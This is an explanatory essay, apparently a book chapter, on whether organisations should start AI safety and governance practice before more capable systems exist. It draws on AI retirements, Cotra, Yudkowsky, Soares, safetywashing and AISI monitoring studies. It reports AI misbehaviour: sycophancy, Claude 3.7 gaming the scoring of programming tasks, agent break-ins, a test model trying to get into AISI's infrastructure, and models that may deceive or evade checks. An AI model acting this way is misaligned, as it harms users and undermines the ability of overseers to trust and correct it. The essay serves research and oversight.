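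The supplier should cancel the agent's login and access keys on the last day, because nobody will be watching them afterwards. It should mark the inventory entry as retired and keep it. It also needs to keep records of past decisions, including the reasons and the system version, for as long as people can appeal or sue. If an AI developer retires the underlying model, nobody can rerun the old cases, so the supplier must save the evidence beforehand. It should delete other personal data, including the vendor's copies.

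Switching a system off doesn't correct the decisions it has already made. When the system refused 10,000 applications for a discount, 9,800 people never appealed. If 5% of a random sample of these people should have received the discount, the system wrongly refused about 490 of the 9,800. Reassessing everyone at 15 minutes each would take 2,450 hours and cost £49,000 at £20 an hour, or £100 for each person wrongly refused. If the discount is worth £150 a year, the supplier should reassess everyone, pay the arrears without making anyone apply, and correct any records it has passed to debt collectors or credit agencies.

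The Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, that estimated welfare recipients' debts by averaging their annual income. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, but left people out of pocket for another six months before promising, in May 2020, to repay A$721 million to about 373,000 people.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Withdrawal can also hurt people who rely on a system. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. That April, the company had reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Many users protested the removal, and within days OpenAI let paying customers select GPT-4o again. On 29 January 2026 it gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business customers could keep using it in their custom assistants until 3 April.

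OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. The figure also understates demand, because people on the free service couldn't choose the model.

Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest against the first removal and found two main kinds of loss. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, while others had become attached to it as a companion. Having no choice made both groups angrier. Posts by protesters can't show how many people were harmed or how badly, but losing the model was plausibly serious for someone who talked to it every night and to few other people.

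Users' attachment to a harmful model is a poor reason to keep it running, and may itself be a sign of harm. By the time of the second announcement, families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. Retiring the model was probably right, but OpenAI gave individuals too little notice. They had 15 days, even if they regarded the model as a companion, while businesses had 64 days to replace it in their custom assistants. OpenAI could have given individuals at least as long as businesses, with repeated reminders and a clear route to human support.

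The energy supplier would face a smaller version of this problem if it closed its website assistant. A deaf customer may depend on the chat window for the same reason that another customer depends on the phone line. Before switching the assistant off, the supplier should identify the customers who depend on it and have staff answer their written messages.

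## The arguments for starting before more capable systems arrive

People who want an organisation to start this work now give two reasons. Its present systems already affect people, and practice with them should help it handle more capable ones later. The second reason assumes that what people learn from today's systems will still work on later ones. An organisation that waited two years, however, would probably find better tools, clearer laws and AI systems that make fewer mistakes.

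### Present harms

The simplest argument depends only on the systems already in use. It has three premises: these systems harm people now, the practices prevent some of that harm, and the prevented harm is worth more than the work costs. For example, the retailer's assistant costs customers $6,000 a month through wrong answers. If an $18,000 repair halves that loss, the savings cover its cost in six months. If the retailer waits two years for a better model, customers lose $72,000 that the repair would have saved. The retailer may still prefer to wait, because it would pay for the repair and its customers would get most of the benefit.

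The second premise is the least certain, because only two of the 161 studies of responsible AI in industry included controlled experiments. The argument is therefore stronger for a single control, whose effect an organisation can measure, than for a whole governance programme. It also justifies only work that is worthwhile now, so it gives the retailer no reason to prepare for an agent it hasn't bought.

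Most published safety research is already practical. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023. About two-thirds proposed or tested a way to reduce a risk, and very few dealt explicitly with human extinction. Kasirzadeh argues that visible benefits now can also build support for work on more distant dangers. However, a count of papers doesn't measure which risks are largest.

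### The time it takes to build skills

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) argues in detail for practising on existing models. People will eventually have to supervise models that know more than they do, and in some subjects existing models already know more than some of their users. Practice in those subjects should teach useful skills, which researchers would rather learn before they have to rush.

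Cotra's example was GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. It had learned enough about illness to give better advice than strangers on the internet, but it tended to imitate them. Cotra proposed a kind of experiment called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a model that is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. The less skilled group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without the experts' help, and the researchers then compare the results with the experts' own. For instance, people who can't program might supervise a model that writes code. The researchers would learn which explanations, tools and ways of dividing up a task help people judge work they couldn't do themselves.

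In the comments, Cotra conceded that sandwiching might be hard without new ideas, but argued that attempting it could help produce them. A reader replied that similar problems are centuries old. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows how to write one, yet together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert would. This comparison is a good reason to expect slow progress, and therefore to begin early.

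Some evidence suggests that safeguards improve with practice. AISI's testers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is a roughly 40-fold improvement, and it may understate the progress if the testers were also getting better. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The result also concerns people attacking a model, which is a different problem from a model working against its supervisors.

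Cotra's argument applies mainly to researchers who can train models. The energy supplier learns something useful by listing its AI systems, but it doesn't learn how to supervise a model with more knowledge than its staff.

### Practice at hard decisions

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar argument about companies in 2023. An AI company may one day have to do something good for the world but bad for its profits, such as withholding a lucrative model. Investors could sue, employees with shares could revolt, and it might be unclear who has the authority to decide. A company can deal with these obstacles more easily before the stakes are high. Karnofsky therefore recommended that AI companies give their boards the legal freedom to put the public first, rehearse difficult scenarios, practise deciding what to publish or release, and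 warn investors in advance. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife had equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so this advice went against his financial interest.

OpenAI's record is consistent with the argument that practice improves later decisions. It released the update that flattered users in 2025, then cancelled a model over its behaviour in 2026. However, the second decision was easier, and two decisions by one company aren't enough to establish that practice made the difference.

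People can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. A supervisor who pauses a refund agent at a cost of £400 a day learns how to pause it, but not how to resist a chief executive who stands to lose £4 million. A committee that approves 50 harmless systems in a row has mostly practised approving them. In at least one exercise a year, the directors should therefore have to decide whether to stop the product that earns the most.

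### Failures that appear only in use

AI developers argue for learning from deployed systems because tests can't anticipate everything that people will do with a model. OpenAI has made this argument publicly since at least 2023. A series of small releases reveals some of the remaining failures while the damage is still limited, so developers can correct them before releasing something more powerful.

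The evidence for the first premise is strong. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its 2025 update and the new ways its model for long tasks failed in 2026. The last premise depends on whether the developer looks for such failures. Much of the harm from these failures also falls on users, who did not agree to take part in an experiment, while the developer earns money from the release. A trial with staff or volunteers would provide much of the same information. The argument therefore supports closely monitoring released systems much more than it supports releasing new ones.

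Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter, makes a related case for trial and error. The developer trains a model and checks it in perhaps half a dozen largely independent ways. If a check finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause and retrains from an earlier stage. The developer also keeps monitoring the model after release. Anthropic did something like this with Claude 3.7, when tests of partly trained versions showed the model gaming the scoring of programming tasks. Changes to the training partly solved the problem.

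### Systems that become hard to change

David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The energy supplier already has evidence of how its refund agent fails, and a few staff can still process refunds by hand. In three years those staff may have left, and both the accounts department and the tool that predicts missed payments may rely on the agent's records. Switching off the agent would then disrupt refunds, accounts and missed-payment predictions.

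Collingridge's dilemma is also a warning against acting too early. An organisation that writes 80 pages of rules for chatbots may find that nobody can change them just as its staff start using agents. Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. When dealing with a supplier, an organisation might sign a short contract, keep logs in a format that other software can read, and have two clerks keep up their knowledge of the manual procedure. Each measure would be useful under a wide range of assumptions about future AI capabilities.

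### Methods that stop working

Practice helps little if the later task is too different. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, expects this problem with alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. Two of his premises are that an unaligned system above some level of ability would kill everyone, so nobody could correct the mistake, and that some problems will appear only above that level. He accepts that people can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but argues that they will still have to succeed on "the first critical try".

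Deception is the clearest example. A model that can't tell when people are testing it can't behave well only during tests, but a more capable model might be able to do both. Yudkowsky reasons that if deception appears about midway through the sequence of such problems, half of the alignment problems of very capable systems will first appear after it. By then, good test results might be weak evidence of how a system behaves outside tests.

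In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that AI systems' good behaviour is likely to break down as they become more capable. A system that learns to think accurately gets better at many tasks at once, because the same methods of reasoning work in physics, biology and business, but nothing comparable pulls its goals towards what people want. Evolution "trained" humans to have children by making food and sex pleasurable, but once humans were clever enough, they invented contraception, which let them have sex for pleasure without having children. Soares expects AI models to do increasingly well on measures of alignment before their behaviour breaks down in a similar way.

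Other researchers disagree about how far to take this. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment will carry over to new situations better than ability does. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the systems, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but calls the problem unsolved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Models' current limits become less reassuring each year as they overtake experts at more tasks.

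A reader who replied to Hubinger's essay thinks alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times, recover and learn. This is the main point in dispute with Yudkowsky. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 mildly support the reader's view, since both companies found out, told the victims and changed their procedures. But those break-ins were discovered because the agents left traces, and any by an agent that hid its tracks would be missing from the record.

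Kasirzadeh answers the objection with the history of aviation, in which simple aircraft inspections developed over decades into today's strict airworthiness rules. That history is encouraging for accidents that investigators can study afterward. Aviation had thousands of crashes to learn from, and none of them ended the industry or caused human extinction.

Anthropic's essay accepts that trial and error has a limit. Once systems reason much better than people do, especially about safety, they may get around the checks in ways no human tester thought of. Anthropic hopes that slightly weaker AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. This is possible, but the argument then also depends on developers being able to trust those systems.

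Even if Yudkowsky is right, practice on present systems has value, but it can't be the whole plan for anyone who intends to build a system they might have only one chance to get right. Hospitals and insurers don't intend to build such a system, so for them the objection is mainly a reason not to assume that controls for today's tools will work for every future tool.

### False confidence

Routine compliance could do harm if it persuades people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Suppose the energy supplier's refund agent passes six reviews in a row, and the supplier raises the agent's payment limit after each one, taking it from £50 to £500. If every review used the same 300 questions about small refunds, none of them tested how the agent handles large ones.

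Soares similarly predicts that AI developers' improving alignment scores could create "a false sense of security". A developer can also mislead itself by retraining a model until it passes its tests. Suppose the tests catch 95% of dangerous models and pass every safe one. If half of the training attempts produce a dangerous model, a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If 99 attempts in 100 produce one, the chance is 83% with the same tests.

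The developer doesn't know which situation it is in, but the number of failures is a clue. The chance of ten failures in a row before the first pass is about 1 in 1,700 if half the attempts are dangerous, and about 54% if nearly all of them are. A model that passes after many failures therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes at the first attempt. According to Anthropic's essay, repeated attempts also gradually select for models that can evade the tests, particularly when a developer has only two or three kinds of test.

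This is a reason to record, beside every good result, the faults that the test could not have found, but it is not a reason to test less. A pass on one task should also not count as evidence for giving the system a different task.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

Some work labelled "safety" may add little to what developers would achieve anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how closely scores on popular safety tests followed general ability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined scores on 12 ability tests, including mathematics and medical questions, into a single number. This number captured about 71% of the variation in the ability scores. They then ranked the models by this number and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated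 and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
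| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Scores on the SAT and ACT math sections have a correlation of about 0.82. By that standard, the ETHICS and TruthfulQA benchmarks measure almost the same thing as a test of a model's ability. A developer could train a larger model, see these scores rise and announce progress on safety. Sycophancy is different, because the more capable models flattered users more.

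The study used only 26 models, several of them from the same families. With a sample that small, correlations as high as 0.29 or 0.33 would quite often appear by chance even if the true correlation were zero. The models are also old now, and training methods have changed. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't prove a test is good.

The energy supplier's customers benefit equally from fewer wrong answers whether the improvement comes from safety research or a more capable model, but the source matters a lot when deciding whether to start early. If the next model will reduce a problem anyway, that is a reason to wait, at least when the harm in the meantime is small. Early work is most valuable on problems that stay the same or get worse as models improve, such as flattery and unequal treatment.

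Safety work also risks making AI more powerful. Cotra acknowledges that impressive demonstrations could attract more investment to AI, and that the proposed research overlaps with what a profit-seeking company would do. To separate the two, Cotra excludes projects that only make a model larger. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of essays, likewise argues that safety research should avoid advancing general capabilities. Safety is hard to separate from capability when an assistant improves at giving medical advice, because the improvement makes it both safer and more useful.

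### Limited effort and who sets the priorities

One objection is that work on current systems takes time from work on future ones. This objection is strongest inside AI developers, where the same researcher could work on flattery in today's models or on deception in future ones. It also applies to governments and charities that fund research. It is much weaker for a hospital, because a patient-safety officer who stopped checking sepsis alerts would not do alignment research instead.

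Some AI ethics researchers object to basing today's priorities on future systems. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that the letter's talk of imagined future AI drew attention away from harm that companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and concentrating power. They also argued that people and companies are responsible for this harm, and that describing AI as a powerful mind helps them avoid blame.

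Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in 2019 that the split between near-term and long-term concerns was a mistake. Both groups want systems that are reliable and that people can understand, and the rules and institutions set up for present systems will influence how society deals with later ones. Kasirzadeh makes much the same point about borrowing from aviation, medicine and computer security.

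The two sides have common ground, but they would sometimes spend money differently. Suppose the energy supplier has £50,000. It could spend almost all of it on finding the customers whom a system wrongly refused a discount, or it could build software to review its agents' logs, which would become more useful as the agents take on more work. Gebru and colleagues' argument supports spending the money on the customers. So does ordinary fairness, because the supplier caused their losses, and a possible benefit from future systems is a poor reason not to repay them.

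### Testing the transfer claim

The claim that practice will carry over to more capable systems combines several claims, and the one about monitoring has the most important recent evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. One monitoring method is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this method promising but imperfect and warned that it might be fragile.

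In May 2026 AISI published a study of how oversight could get worse, based partly on 25 expert interviews and summarised in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* It examined five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal calculations, its memory, and training that encourages honesty. AISI has since used its pre-release tests to track the properties that make models monitorable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

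This finding counts against the idea that a company can build a monitoring system now and keep using it. But it also supports starting early, because developers are now making the design choices that determine whether people will be able to follow what later models do. If they wait until monitoring fails, they may have to redesign models that millions of people depend on, which is an example of Collingridge's dilemma. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters all the more because alignment is unsolved.

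Some monitoring works without readable reasoning. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI says the incident caused no damage and leaked no information. Alerts about unexpected network traffic will probably remain useful for longer than methods that rely on the model's own account of its plans. However, one success is little evidence of how often such alerts miss something.

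The table applies the same questions to six practices.

| Practice | What would carry over | What this assumes | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A record of owners, access and connected systems | Staff can find every agent and tell what it can reach | Mixed: a Homeland Security translation tool ran for about a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed |
| Stop authority | Permission to act, a working switch and a fallback | The system can't prevent the stop, and the organisation can manage without it | Mixed: OpenAI cancelled a model, but xAI let Grok keep posting for hours |
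| Incident reporting | The habit of reporting early and telling others | Early failures are survivable and resemble later ones | Fairly good: OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to find incidents of its own |
| Behavioural tests | Methods of sampling and setting pass marks, but few of the test questions | The system behaves the same way in tests and in use | Weak: models may recognise tests, and many safety scores follow ability |
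| Human approval | Rules about which decisions need a person | People can judge the output in the time they have | Weak: even experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions |
| Monitoring | Logs, thresholds and staff who respond to alerts | People can still follow what the system does | Getting worse: Taylor and colleagues found that several supporting properties are weakening |

Inventories, stop authority and incident reporting mainly organise people, who will change less than models do. Tests, approval and monitoring require somebody to judge what a model has done, which gets harder as the model's work becomes more difficult to understand. Even in the first group, stop authority would fail against a system that could copy itself elsewhere, and incident reporting couldn't help after a failure that left no one able to act on the report. Most of the evidence in the table also comes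 from single cases.

### Hospitals, insurers and AI developers

The benefit to current patients is reason enough for a hospital to test its sepsis alerts and find out which cases they miss. The prospect of more capable systems should affect only close decisions. Suppose a yearly drill, in which staff work without the hospital's AI scheduling tool, costs £2,000 and saves an expected £1,600 by shortening real outages. The drill is worth holding if the practice is worth at least another £400 for handling later systems, which is plausible. If the drill cost £20,000, the case for it would depend almost entirely on guesses about the future, and the hospital should spend the money on nurses instead. A hospital also has less freedom than most organisations to learn from mistakes, because it can't go back and treat a patient in the hours when treatment would have worked.

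An insurer can usually correct a wrong decision with money, so it can learn more safely from live use. It also has more reason to plan for the next few years, because its costs depend on how it checks decisions. Checking every decision already takes about 17 people, and would take about 50 if better software tripled the number of decisions. Learning which decisions it can reverse would therefore prepare it for growth better than hiring and training people to approve everything.

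The argument about later systems matters much more for an AI developer, because the developer decides what those systems will be like. Present harms alone wouldn't justify much research on deception by models that don't exist yet, or accepting weaker performance so that people can still follow a model's reasoning. The objections also apply most strongly to developers. A good record with current models doesn't prove that a far more capable one will be safe, so a developer needs separate work on failures it hasn't seen. In one exercise described in Anthropic's essay, researchers deliberately build a misaligned model and try to get it past every check. If they fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, according to the essay, because there are many possible misaligned models that they didn't build.

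### What would count against starting early

People can check the transfer claim's predictions. When the energy supplier replaces the model behind its refund agent, it can record which faults its old tests find and which it discovers in other ways. If the old tests catch only two of the 20 faults it finds in six months, they carried over badly, even if the people who wrote them learned something. Similar results across many organisations would be a good reason to spend less on building large test collections in advance.

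Researchers could also compare organisations that began years ago with ones that have just started. When both adopt a new kind of agent, the experienced ones should contain incidents faster and know sooner which customers to contact. If newcomers using the latest tools do equally well within a few months, the main drawback of waiting is the harm that happens in the meantime. Careful companies tend to start early, so researchers would have to control for caution before attributing a difference in incident rates to experience.

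A worse result would be that experienced organisations give their systems more access and therefore suffer more serious incidents. That would support the worry about false confidence, though it would count more against how organisations do this work today than against doing it at all.

No result of this kind would settle the dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares, because they expect methods to keep working until models become dangerous. Soares admits this is inconvenient, since people who doubt the argument now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. Soares says the prediction could change with, for example, a real technical understanding of intelligence, or models that pass certain thresholds of ability without the methods failing as expected. But nobody has defined those thresholds precisely, and Soares expects to recognise them only on seeing them.
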